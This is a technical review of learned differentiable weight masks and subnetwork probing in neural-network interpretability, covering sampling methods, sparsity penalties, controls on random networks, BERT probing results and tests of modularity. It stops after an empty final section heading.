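# Subnetwork probing and differentiable weight masks for finding functional modules

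## How a learned mask isolates part of a trained network

A learned mask is a tool for finding which part of a neural network does a particular job. A researcher freezes the weights of a trained network and learns a multiplier for each weight or component. Every multiplier ends at 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). If the remaining part can still do the job, it may be where the network does it. The technique grew out of pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting weights, and is now used in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks to look for linguistic skills in the language model BERT. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used them to ask whether networks consist of specialised, reusable parts.

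Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then adds up the products and passes the sum on, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change, repeating this many thousands of times. Masking starts after training, when the network's own weights are frozen, meaning they no longer change. Multiplying a weight by 0 cuts its connection, multiplying it by 1 leaves the connection as it was, and the connections that remain form a subnetwork. The target task is what the subnetwork has to do, such as addition alone when the full network can both add and multiply.

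### From subsets to probabilities

A network with N weights has 2^N subsets of weights, so trying them all to find the smallest one that does the task is infeasible for a large network. Cao and colleagues mask 72 matrices in BERT, each 768 by 768, for a total of about 42.5 million weights. The number of possible subsets has about 12.8 million digits. Testing the weights one at a time would take far less computation, but it can miss interactions between them. For example, a network may still do the task after losing either of two connections, but fail after losing both.

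Gradient descent can train millions of parameters, but only if they can change by small amounts, so it can't directly train a multiplier that must be either 0 or 1. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) made each multiplier random and trained its distribution instead. Each weight is still either kept or removed, but its probability of being kept can change slightly, for example from 0.90 to 0.89, and this slightly changes the average loss. They wanted smaller networks, so they trained the weights and multipliers together, whereas interpretability researchers freeze the weights and train only the multipliers.

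The training loop then runs as follows.

1. Draw a multiplier for every weight, from a distribution that the weight's own mask parameter controls.
2. Multiply each frozen weight by its multiplier.
3. Run the masked network on examples of the target task and measure the loss.
4. Add a sparsity penalty, which grows with the expected size of the subnetwork.
5. Compute the gradient of the total and update the mask parameters, leaving the weights alone.

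After many training steps, the researcher rounds every multiplier to 0 or 1. Csordás and colleagues start every weight with a 0.9 chance of being kept, and draw four to eight masks per batch of examples to make the gradient less noisy. Cao and colleagues draw one mask at each step. Although the method otherwise trains only the mask, they also train a small classification layer on top of BERT, since BERT does not produce grammatical labels by itself.

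The mask values are restricted to 0 or 1, so the mask can only keep or remove each weight. Csordás and colleagues point out that free multipliers could rescale the weights arbitrarily, and so change the function that the network computes.

### Two samplers

Louizos and colleagues draw their multipliers from what they call the hard concrete distribution. Take a random number U between 0 and 1 and a mask parameter θ, and compute

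S = σ((log U − log(1 − U) + θ) / β),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the values crowd towards the two ends. S itself never quite reaches 0 or 1. So the recipe stretches it to 1.2S − 0.1 and clips whatever falls outside the range. An S of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and clips to 0; an S of 0.5 stays at 0.5; an S of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and clips to 1. Anything below one twelfth ends at exactly 0. With θ at 0 and β at 0.5, roughly half of all draws land exactly on 0 or 1, and the rest fall in between, where the gradient can get hold of them.

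In-between mask values help during training but are a problem at the end, when each component has to be either kept or removed. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold that in effect keeps a component if its multiplier is more likely than not to be above 0. Other ways of fixing the mask can severely reduce accuracy. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) reports that in pruning experiments on image classifiers, replacing the random number with its average, as Louizos and colleagues had suggested, gave accuracy close to random guessing once more than 90% of the weights were removed.

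Csordás and colleagues use a different sampler, the Gumbel-sigmoid, and make it binary from the start. Each weight has a parameter l, its logit, and each draw uses two random numbers between 0 and 1:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

If s is above 0.5, the multiplier is 1; otherwise it is 0. Take a logit l of 2.2 and a temperature τ of 1. If the random numbers U₁ and U₂ are both 0.5, the ratio of their logarithms is 1 and the correction is 0, so s = σ(2.2) = 0.90 and the weight is kept. If U₁ is 0.1 and U₂ is 0.9, the ratio is about 21.9 and the correction is its logarithm, 3.08, so s = σ(−0.88) = 0.29 and the weight is dropped for this draw. Over many draws, the weight is kept nine times out of ten. It is kept whenever U₁ exceeds U₂ raised to the power e^l, and averaging over both numbers gives a probability of 1 − 1/(e^l + 1) = σ(l), which does not depend on the temperature.

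A hard cut at 0.5 has no useful slope, so the method uses a straight-through gradient. The forward pass uses the 0 or the 1, while the backward pass computes the gradient as if the multiplier had been s. This allows a removed weight to return. In the second draw above, the network ran without the weight, but the gradient can still raise its logit if the weight would have helped. Louizos and colleagues had rejected this technique because its gradients are biased. Csordás and colleagues reply that the error cannot build up here, because every path of the gradient passes through at most one such step.

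Both samplers remain in use. Haider and colleagues use hard concrete masks, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies Gumbel-sigmoid masks to speech models. Some researchers don't use random sampling. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, prefer continuous sparsification, which starts with a soft mask and gradually hardens it during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a step function and substitute the slope of a sigmoid for its missing gradient.

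### How hard to push for a small subnetwork

Without a penalty, removing harmless weights does little to lower the loss. For hard concrete masks, the penalty is the probability that each multiplier is above 0, σ(θ − β log(0.1/1.1)), averaged or summed over the weights. Csordás and colleagues instead sum the logits. In both cases, a coefficient on the penalty controls the tradeoff between accuracy and subnetwork size.

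If the coefficient is too low, the mask is nearly meaningless. For a weight with no bearing on the target task, the penalty barely lowers its chance of being kept, which stays near the starting value of 0.9 and rounds to "keep". The same happens in the masks for other tasks, so unrelated tasks seem to share most of the network. If the coefficient is too high, training removes weights that the task needs. To choose a value, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on everything the network can do, raise the coefficient until performance begins to drop, then lower it until the masked network keeps, say, 95% of its original performance. Cao and colleagues leave the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half, and then hold it constant.

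Redundancy can make a learned mask unusable even when its settings are chosen carefully. When Csordás and colleagues masked networks that follow short text commands, the input layer had so many interchangeable sets of connections that each was unlikely to be selected, and rounding then deleted the whole layer. They had to shrink the word representations to get usable masks.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) consider this tuning a serious weakness of mask learning, along with unstable training and the need to train a new mask for each level of sparsity. Their alternative uses no penalty. At each step, it draws a random budget and lets through roughly that many components, so it learns a single ranking that works for all sizes. In their comparison, training separate masks across the range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

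### What one multiplier covers

A single multiplier can also apply to a group of weights. Cao and colleagues' method can assign one multiplier to each weight in BERT's 72 matrices (42.5 million multipliers), to each neuron (55,296), or to each matrix (72).

How finely to mask a network depends on the question. Csordás and colleagues mask individual weights because two functions can share a neuron while using entirely different weights. Haider and colleagues want to know which neurons matter. A weight mask is poorly suited to that, since a neuron stays active until the mask has cut all its incoming connections. They instead train masks for blocks, attention heads (the units that move information between words) and neurons all at once, and removing a block removes everything inside it. Finer masks can separate functions that coarser ones lump together, but they also give the optimiser far more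 freedom to fit the target task.

### Inverted masks and overlap

If a subnetwork can do the task on its own, its weights are sufficient for the task, but the full network may not depend on them because it may have another way to compute the same answer. Inverting the mask tests for this dependence by removing the weights the original mask kept and restoring the rest.

Lepori and colleagues study image networks that pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the rule is that two shapes must touch and one must lie inside the other. They train a mask on the "inside" half of the rule. If the network handles the two halves in separate places, the subnetwork should do well on cases that depend on "inside" and badly on cases that depend on "touching", and the inverted mask should produce the opposite pattern. If the halves are entangled, performance should drop equally on both kinds of case.

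Csordás and colleagues concede that the test gives a clear result only when the two functions share no weights. If addition and multiplication both need the same input layer, inverting the addition mask removes that layer and ruins multiplication too. The test also misleads if the network contains a spare copy of the subnetwork, because the network still works after the original is removed, even if it normally uses the original.

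The overlap between two tasks' masks directly measures how much the tasks share weights. It is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them (intersection over union, or IoU). If one mask keeps 4 weights, the other keeps 6, and 2 weights appear in both, the masks cover 8 weights together and the IoU is 2/8, or 0.25. The IoU is also 0.25 if the first mask keeps only 2 weights and the second keeps those 2 plus 6 others, even though the smaller subnetwork is now entirely inside the larger one. To distinguish these cases, Csordás and colleagues also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller subnetwork, which gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

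For comparison, two masks that each keep a random half of the weights have an expected overlap of about a third. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks on the same task in the same small image network and found an average overlap of 93% across 100 pairs, so the procedure is fairly repeatable, at least in that network. This doesn't show that the masks isolate a module the network already had, because training could create the same new subnetwork both times.

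### Masks on random weights

A mask is trained on the target task, so the main worry about the method is that the mask may create the skill it appears to find. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks whose random weights were never trained. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where guessing scores 10%, the masked network reached 95.3%, against 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a masked four-layer convolutional network reached 65.4%, or 71.7% when the surviving weights were scaled up to make up for the missing ones, against 75.4% for ordinary training. The random networks had no skill at these tasks before masking, so the masks created it, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is itself a kind of training.

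*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) explains why a large random network is likely to contain a good subnetwork. Let q be the tiny chance that a given subnetwork is good, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a billion and S is ten billion, that chance is below one in 20,000, and real networks have vastly more subnetworks than that. Because subnetworks overlap, this is an intuition rather than a proof. The paper also reports a subnetwork of a large random network that matches a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on the photographs of ImageNet. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proves that a wide enough random transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, very probably contains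 a subnetwork that approximates any given transformer of similar structure. The proof leaves out normalisation layers. In the paper's experiments, masked random versions of GPT-2 came close to the loss of trained ones.

High accuracy after masking is therefore weak evidence that the network already had the skill. One way to check is to train the same kind of mask on a reset model, in which random weights replace the learned ones, and measure how much accuracy remains.

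Csordás and colleagues also applied a finished mask to roughly half of a trained network's layers and left the other half whole. If the masked layers had begun to compute something new, the unmasked layers should have been unable to use it, and accuracy should have dropped sharply. It fell only a little in almost every case; the exception was one very large network with its early layers masked. This is decent evidence that the masks picked out existing computations, but the conditions were favorable because the target tasks came from the network's own training data, which made picking out the existing solution the best available strategy.

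Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, train a mask for a task that the full network does badly. Their model translates English into Japanese, and its training data never contained a phrase like "in the room" attached to an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model gets 47% of such sentences right. After the mask is trained on other sentences of this kind, the resulting subnetwork gets 91% right. Kumon and Yanaka take this to mean that part of the model already had a working method. They may be right, but the mask was trained on the construction that the model's training left out, so one would expect this improvement whether or not the model already had such a method.

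## Subnetwork probing: three language tasks in BERT

The worry that a tool may create the skill it appears to find predates learned masks and began with probes. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech. If a probe predicts the property well, the activations may encode it, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples. A weaker probe is less able to learn the task itself, but it can miss properties the network does encode. For instance, a linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it misses more complicated patterns.

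Cao and colleagues try to get around this tradeoff by removing weights instead of adding them. A conventional probe stacks new layers on top of BERT, while subnetwork probing uses hard concrete masks to look for a part of BERT that can already do the task. It still trains a classification head, so it does add some weights. For two of the tasks the head is a single linear layer with 768 weights per label, and for the third it scores pairs of words. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues dropped the head when they used the method as a baseline for finding circuits.

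### Three tasks and two reset models

The study probes bert-base-uncased, a BERT model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, on three tasks. In the sentence "Ada visited Paris", part-of-speech tagging labels "visited" as a verb. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, so "Ada" is labeled the subject of "visited". Named entity recognition marks "Ada" as a person and "Paris" as a place. Each task has between 12,500 and 14,000 training sentences.

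Cao and colleagues compare the mask, which here has one multiplier per neuron (55,296 in total), with a probe and with fine-tuning. The probe uses a single hidden layer to transform BERT's final output before passing it to the same kind of head, and has about 1.18 million trainable parameters. Fine-tuning trains all of BERT's weights and gives a rough upper limit on performance.

They run all three methods on BERT and on two reset models. The first has random weights in its 12 layers but keeps BERT's learned word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. The second has random weights in both its layers and its embeddings. An ideal probe would score high on BERT and low on both reset models.

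| Task | Network | Subnetwork | One-layer probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | BERT | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Layers reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependencies | BERT | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Layers reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entities | BERT | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
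| | Layers reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On BERT itself, the subnetwork beats the one-layer probe on every task, by ten points in parsing and about three in the other two. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, some of this advantage comes from the mask's ability to change all 12 layers, while the probe uses only the output of the last one. The mask can therefore recover information that the probe can't, such as a word's part of speech if BERT computes it early and partly discards it later.

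The paper's other claim, that the mask learns less from random networks, has much weaker support. The subnetwork scores lower than the one-layer probe in three of the six reset comparisons and higher in three. The only large gap is in named entities with everything reset, where the subnetwork scores 30.83 and the probe 53.25. The other gaps are under three points, and the paper gives single scores without error ranges. The subnetwork's nearly three-point advantage in parsing with everything reset also disappears under a stronger sparsity penalty, where it scores higher than the probe, 43.36 to 42.81.

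The claim is easier to defend if it is about how far each method's score falls between BERT and a reset model. In parsing, resetting everything lowers the subnetwork's score by 47 points, compared with 34 for the one-layer probe, and the subnetwork's score falls further in all six comparisons. But outside the one big gap, this is mostly because the subnetwork does better on BERT, rather than because it learns less from a random network.

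The part-of-speech scores also show that some of these comparisons reveal little. When only the layers are reset, all three methods score between 86 and 88, including fine-tuning, which trains everything. Most words have a usual part of speech, so the embeddings, which are not reset, are nearly enough for the task. Only about six of the subnetwork's 93 points depend on what BERT's layers learned.

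The results also depend on the sparsity penalty. At the highest penalty Cao and colleagues tried, the subnetwork found in BERT scored lower than the one found in the model with reset layers, both for parts of speech (84.86 against 86.10) and for named entities (50.67 against 57.56). Someone who ran only that setting might have concluded that BERT's training made it worse at these tasks.

Reset models have a more general problem as a control. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replace the classification head with a learned prefix, a set of trained vectors placed before the input, and have the language model GPT-2 predict the label as its next token. On a reset GPT-2, this method tags parts of speech with 13.14% accuracy, barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). On the trained GPT-2 it reaches 94.28%, which makes it close to an ideal probe by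 the standard of reset models.

They then gave every distinct word a random tag and trained the prefix to predict the tags, which it did with 74.48% accuracy on the trained GPT-2. GPT-2 can't have learned these made-up tags in pre-training, so the prefix must have learned them. Li and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in such control tasks, since accuracy fell to 7.66% on the reset model and so depends on the network as well as the probe. But it also means that a tool can fail on a random network and still add something new to a trained one. The same could be true of masks, which earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues used as an alternative to fine-tuning.

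### Counting the probe in bits

A better argument for subnetwork probing is based on how much information the mask can hold. Cao and colleagues measure a probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to store its parameters. A multiplier that is either 0 or 1 takes one bit. An ordinary parameter takes more, depending on its range and precision. For example, a number between −1 and 1 stored in steps of 1/512 has about 1,024 possible values, so it takes 10 bits. Since the right precision is debatable, they plot the one-layer probe twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per parameter.

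They vary the mask's complexity by changing how many weights share a multiplier, in nine steps from one multiplier per matrix to one per weight. For the one-layer probe, they reduce the hidden layer's rank, the number of independent directions that can pass through it, from 768 to 1.

A mask with one multiplier for each of BERT's 72 matrices takes 72 bits and can only keep or delete whole matrices, but it still scores well on part-of-speech tagging and parsing. Seventy-two bits can store only nine letters of plain text, so the mask can't have memorised much about English grammar. The one-layer probe's accuracy drops sharply at around 20,000 bits, and the probe can't be made nearly as small as the mask, because even at rank 1 it has 1,536 parameters. The mask is more accurate than the probe at every level of complexity, even when each of the probe's parameters is counted as only 1 bit.

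This is the strongest evidence in the paper, though the 72 bits don't include the classification head. Both methods have one, so the comparison is fair, but the head may have learned part of the task. A fine mask, with one multiplier per weight, takes 42.5 million bits, which is more than the full one-layer probe takes at 32 bits per parameter (37.7 million). The argument therefore supports coarse masks much better than weight-by-weight ones.

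### Where the subnetworks lie

To see where BERT handles each task, Cao and colleagues raised the penalty as far as they could while staying within 10% of fine-tuning accuracy, then counted the attention weights that survived in each layer. The part-of-speech subnetwork is lowest in the model, followed by dependencies and then named entities. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers on BERT's layers. When Cao and colleagues masked a version of BERT with reset layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers, so the pattern comes from BERT's training rather than the masking procedure.

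The layer order of the tasks may still depend on the method. Li and colleagues masked attention heads in GPT-2, keeping 96 of 144, and compared five tasks. With a linear classification head, named entities were again in higher layers than parts of speech, but the three other tasks were in lower ones, including coreference, which means working out which expressions refer to the same thing. With a learned prefix instead, parts of speech were highest of the five, while a conventional probe placed them lowest. These results all come from the same network, so the layer order from one method is weak evidence about where the network processes each task.

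### Being able to do a task and using the ability

Cao and colleagues' tests show that some of BERT's weights are sufficient for each task, given a trained head. They don't show whether BERT relies on those weights when it processes ordinary text, because every test measures performance on the target task after the other weights have been removed.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of the difference. They train small transformers to turn statements into questions, using data that fits two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from a sentence like "the dogs that do wait don't move", where only the first rule gives the correct "don't the dogs that do wait move?". Partway through training, one model followed the correct rule on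 30% of such sentences. A mask over its 48 attention heads, trained on 100 such sentences, produced a subnetwork that followed the correct rule on 100%. Another mask, trained to get these sentences wrong while still doing well on the original data, produced a subnetwork that followed the correct rule on 0%.

Training the masks probably didn't create these rules. The same procedure failed on random networks, and a second control is more convincing because it uses a trained network. When Ahuja and colleagues added training examples that ruled out the "first auxiliary" rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed it, even with 128 combinations of settings. So the original model very likely contained both rules. But its overall behaviour matched neither, and anyone who found only one of the subnetworks would have badly misjudged what the model does.

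High accuracy doesn't show how a subnetwork does the task, either. Kumon and Yanaka examined the translation subnetwork that got 91% of the unfamiliar sentences right. They edited its activations to erase information about which phrases modify an indirect object. If the subnetwork relied on grammar alone, it should then have failed completely, but its accuracy fell only partly. They conclude that it also uses a shortcut that doesn't depend on grammatical structure, and that the model learned this shortcut early in training.

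Li and colleagues tested more directly whether GPT-2 uses each property. They removed the 96 heads that mattered most for that property and measured the model's loss at predicting text. The loss rose from 3.42 to 7.64 for named entities but only to 7.21 for parts of speech, although parts of speech had the highest probing accuracy. This suggests that how well a probe can read a property is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because most of the increase came from removing so many heads. Removing 96 at random, two-thirds of the total, already raised the loss to 6.94.

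*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a different objection. If the weights a mask removes don't matter, removing them only partly should make no difference. But the mask is trained for good performance with those weights entirely gone, so restoring each to half its original value might well break the subnetwork. The paper considers it very unlikely that such subnetworks would pass this test, and hence unlikely that they reflect the model's own mechanism.

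### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, train the mask to target an intermediate variable instead of the final answer. They guess at this variable, which is something the network might compute along the way. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", it could be whether the subject is singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between "is" and "are".

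The researchers mask neurons within a single attention or feedforward block. The loss is lower when the block's outputs are similar for inputs that share a value of the variable and different for inputs that don't. There is no trained classification head. To test the result, they take one example output for each value and label every new output by its nearest example. They then remove the circuit by inverting the mask and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

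One experiment uses a small transformer trained to compute (a² + b) mod 113. The task requires a² but not b². A linear probe still decodes b² with 100% accuracy, because the activations identify b and the probe can learn the square of each number. Circuit probing gets 54.9% for b². Chance is about 50%, since two different numbers share each square and the example for that square comes from one of them. Circuit probing exceeds 90% for a², so it distinguishes a variable that the model computes from one that a probe can only derive from the activations.

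The removal test would have been misleading on its own, because inverting the b² mask also destroyed the model's accuracy even though the masked neurons didn't compute b². Removal is informative only if the circuit has already passed the first test, and even then the neurons may also serve other functions, as Lepori and colleagues concede.

They also applied the method to subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and found a circuit in the attention block of layer 6. Removing it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with more distracting nouns than the mask had seen in training. Removing the same number of random neurons from outside the circuit did no harm. This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found no single circuit whose removal had a comparable effect, perhaps because several blocks compute the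 same thing. They caution that the method can show that a model performs a computation but can't yet rule one out.

Vinod, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models*, trained masks to make ESM-2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins, fail on one structural category while preserving its predictions for all others. Each of the 39 masks removed less than 3% of the weights. Predictions for the broadest categories became no better than random guessing. Masks trained against random sets of proteins had little selective effect, which suggests that the successful ones reflect a real division in the model's weights. But when Vinod and colleagues passed the masked model's output to a program that predicts protein shapes, accuracy also fell slightly for the proteins that the masks were meant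 to spare, so the division wasn't clean.

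## Testing whether networks specialise and reuse their parts

Cao and colleagues looked for one skill at a time. Testing whether a network is modular means studying several skills together, to see whether the network uses separate parts for different skills and reuses the same part whenever a task requires the same skill. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a part.

### Modules defined by wiring

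One option is to look only at a network's connections and ignore what it does. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) treat a module as a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. They use a clustering algorithm to split a network's neurons into four groups. For each group, they calculate the share of its neurons' total connection strength that leads outside the group, then add the four shares. A lower total means a more modular network.

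Filan and colleagues trained small networks on images and pruned 90% of the weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the total averaged 1.88, so about 47% of a typical group's connection strength led outside it. Shuffling the weights within each layer raised this only to about 50%. All ten networks were more modular than all their 320 shuffled versions, but the difference is small, and Filan and colleagues call the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". On CIFAR-10, only one of ten networks passed the same test, and five were less modular than all their shuffled versions.

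Even a well-separated group of neurons may have no function of its own. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The correct output depended on both digits and on whether their sum was odd or even. Each module could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

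They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, and measured structural modularity as Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Q is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when none do. With about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, Q is 0.4, which counts as very modular, yet the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections were left. It also depended on the two digits being fairly independent and on the network having few neurons or connections to spare. The result shows that wiring alone can't settle whether a cluster has a function, though these are toy networks and it doesn't show that clusters in larger ones lack functions. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) accordingly adds tests of function, such as damaging a cluster, to the clustering method.

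### Modules defined by function

Csordás and colleagues define a module as the set of weights responsible for a chosen function. They too reject neurons as the unit, since two functions can share a neuron without sharing weights. They test for specialisation, meaning that the network uses different weights for very different functions, and for reuse, meaning that it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

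If a network uses separate weights for different functions, learning a new function is less likely to damage an old one. If it reuses its parts, each part learns from more data and works in more situations. Suppose a network has to compute a × b and (c + d) × e, with a, b, c and d all drawn from the same range. The sum c + d covers a wider range than a does, so a multiplier shared by both calculations would learn to handle larger numbers than a × b alone would provide.

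The target tasks are always subsets of what the network learned in training, so the mask shouldn't need to create anything new. This choice also lets Csordás and colleagues measure results as changes in accuracy, which they trust more than raw overlap because it is unclear how much overlap a modular network should have.

### Learning addition twice

"Are Neural Nets Modular?" tests reuse by training networks to compute a + b and c + d, keeping the last two digits of each sum, so that 75 + 85 gives 60. Each pair of numbers has its own input and output units, but the two tasks are identical, so a single adder could do both. The paper tests feedforward networks, which process an input in one pass, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry a memory across several steps. An LSTM could compute both sums with the same weights at different steps. A feedforward network can't, so it receives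 one pair at a time.

They then trained a mask on a + b and inverted it, which removed the weights the mask had selected for that sum. The LSTM scored 2% on a + b, close to the 1% expected from guessing, and 100% on c + d. Removing a single shared adder should have ruined both sums, so the LSTM had learned addition twice. The low score on a + b would not show this by itself, because the first pair has its own input and output connections, and removing those would ruin a + b even if the two sums shared an adder.

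In the test of specialisation, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input that named the operation. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The table shows the accuracy of both kinds of network after a mask is inverted.

| The network computes | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b and c + d | LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% |
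| | Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Addition and multiplication | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| | LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |

Before inversion, the masks separated the two operations well. With an addition mask applied, the networks scored 100% on addition and at most 3% on multiplication, and the feedforward network tended to return the sum even when given a multiplication problem. The networks are therefore partly specialised, since each operation uses some weights that the other does not need. But the operations also share some necessary weights, mostly in the input and output layers, and removing the weights for one operation usually ruins the other. Multiplication suffers less in the feedforward network, probably because addition's subnetwork is much smaller.

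Together, the two experiments suggest that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the functions are alike. Two identical additions shared few weights, while addition and multiplication shared enough to interfere with each other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because reuse requires bringing data from different places to the same weights in the same format. In an ordinary network, only other weights can move the data, and they tend to transform it as they do.

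### Could the masks have missed a shared adder?

To check that masks can detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues built it into a trained feedforward network. They copied the first pair's input and output weights over the second pair's. The hidden layers' input then no longer indicated which pair was being added, so both sums had to use the same adder. New masks showed almost perfect sharing in those layers. This is a good control, and it also shows that a shared adder was possible in this network, although training had not produced one.

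Their other controls provide less evidence about double addition. The 93% overlap between repeated masks comes from an image network, and they note that the figure would be lower in a network with redundant subnetworks. The only large drop in the half-masking test occurred in a double-addition network with four layers of 2,000 units. A version with 800 units per layer showed no large drop. They suspect that the larger network combined several pathways for the same sum, and that masking its early layers cut some of them in half.

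Another result points to spare copies. Csordás and colleagues inverted a mask in the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers whole. This removed the hidden weights for one sum, but the network still scored about 90% on both sums. When they limited the input and output layers to the weights that a mask for the full task keeps, the LSTM scored only 16% on the removed sum. So the network seems to have had another way to add, which used input and output connections that the full-task mask discards. They suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each do the task, but say the cause remains unclear.

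If they are right, these networks learned addition more than twice, which is even less reuse than the main result suggests. But this also weakens the claim that the mask found the weights the network relies on, since the network could still add after losing those weights in its hidden layers. Béna and Goodman found something similar with a different method. When both modules had access to both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both. In both studies, networks with spare capacity tended to learn the same thing in more than one place.

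### Rules or patterns in SCAN

Csordás and colleagues next used masks to investigate a well-known failure on SCAN, a dataset of short commands that a network translates into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks that have learned "walk twice" and "jump", but were never trained on "jump" combined with other words, usually fail on "jump twice". They may have learned a general rule for "twice" but had too little training data to show that "jump" works like "walk". Or they may have learned only patterns that show when to output each action.

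To separate these explanations, they first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all the commands, including combinations with "jump", so the networks had all the evidence they needed. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on a restricted set in which "jump" appears only by itself, and tested the masked network on the held-out combinations. They also trained a mask only on commands with short outputs and tested the masked network on commands with longer outputs.

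If the network has one rule for "twice", the mask has to keep it because "walk twice" needs it, and has to keep whatever produces JUMP because "jump" needs that. "Jump twice" should therefore still work. But accuracy on the held-out commands fell sharply in both networks. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to recognise particular combinations, using separate weights for each, instead of learning a reusable rule.

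The drop shows that the held-out commands need some weights that the restricted ones don't. But I am wary of concluding that the network has no general rule.

 

The penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that handles the restricted commands, which could be a shortcut that exists alongside the rule. Ahuja and colleagues' question-forming model contained two rules at once, and a mask could isolate either. The masked SCAN networks did much better on the held-out commands than networks trained only on the restricted set, so the masks left some of the more general ability in place.

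Kumon and Yanaka reverse this design by leaving certain combinations out of the model's training data but including them when they train the mask. Besides the translation result, they report an improvement from 55% to 91% for a model that turns sentences into logical formulas. They also tested phrases attached to the subject, as in "the friend in the room broke a cup". The full translation model got none of these right, while the subnetwork averaged 57%, with large differences between runs. For logical formulas, the subnetwork reached only 12%.

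These findings are compatible with the SCAN results, because a network that contains several partial methods could lose an ability under one mask and gain one under another. But the rise in accuracy from 0% to 57% makes it especially hard to rule out that the mask itself learned the construction. Kumon and Yanaka also found that a lack of relevant training examples explains part of the original failure. When they added training sentences with relative clauses attached to indirect objects, the full model's accuracy on the indirect-object test improved by about 40% without any mask.

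Csordás and colleagues report the same lack of reuse in other settings. They trained a network on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Relearning the first layer would have been enough for each new task, but the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while the network had spare capacity. In transformers trained on school mathematics, applying masks trained on easy questions lowered accuracy on hard ones, although the same rules apply to both.

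In a CIFAR-10 classifier, masks trained without one class cut accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% and barely affected the others. The effect was stronger in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Filan and colleagues found that dropout also makes networks more clustered, so the structural and functional measures agree on dropout's effect.

### Looking for subroutines

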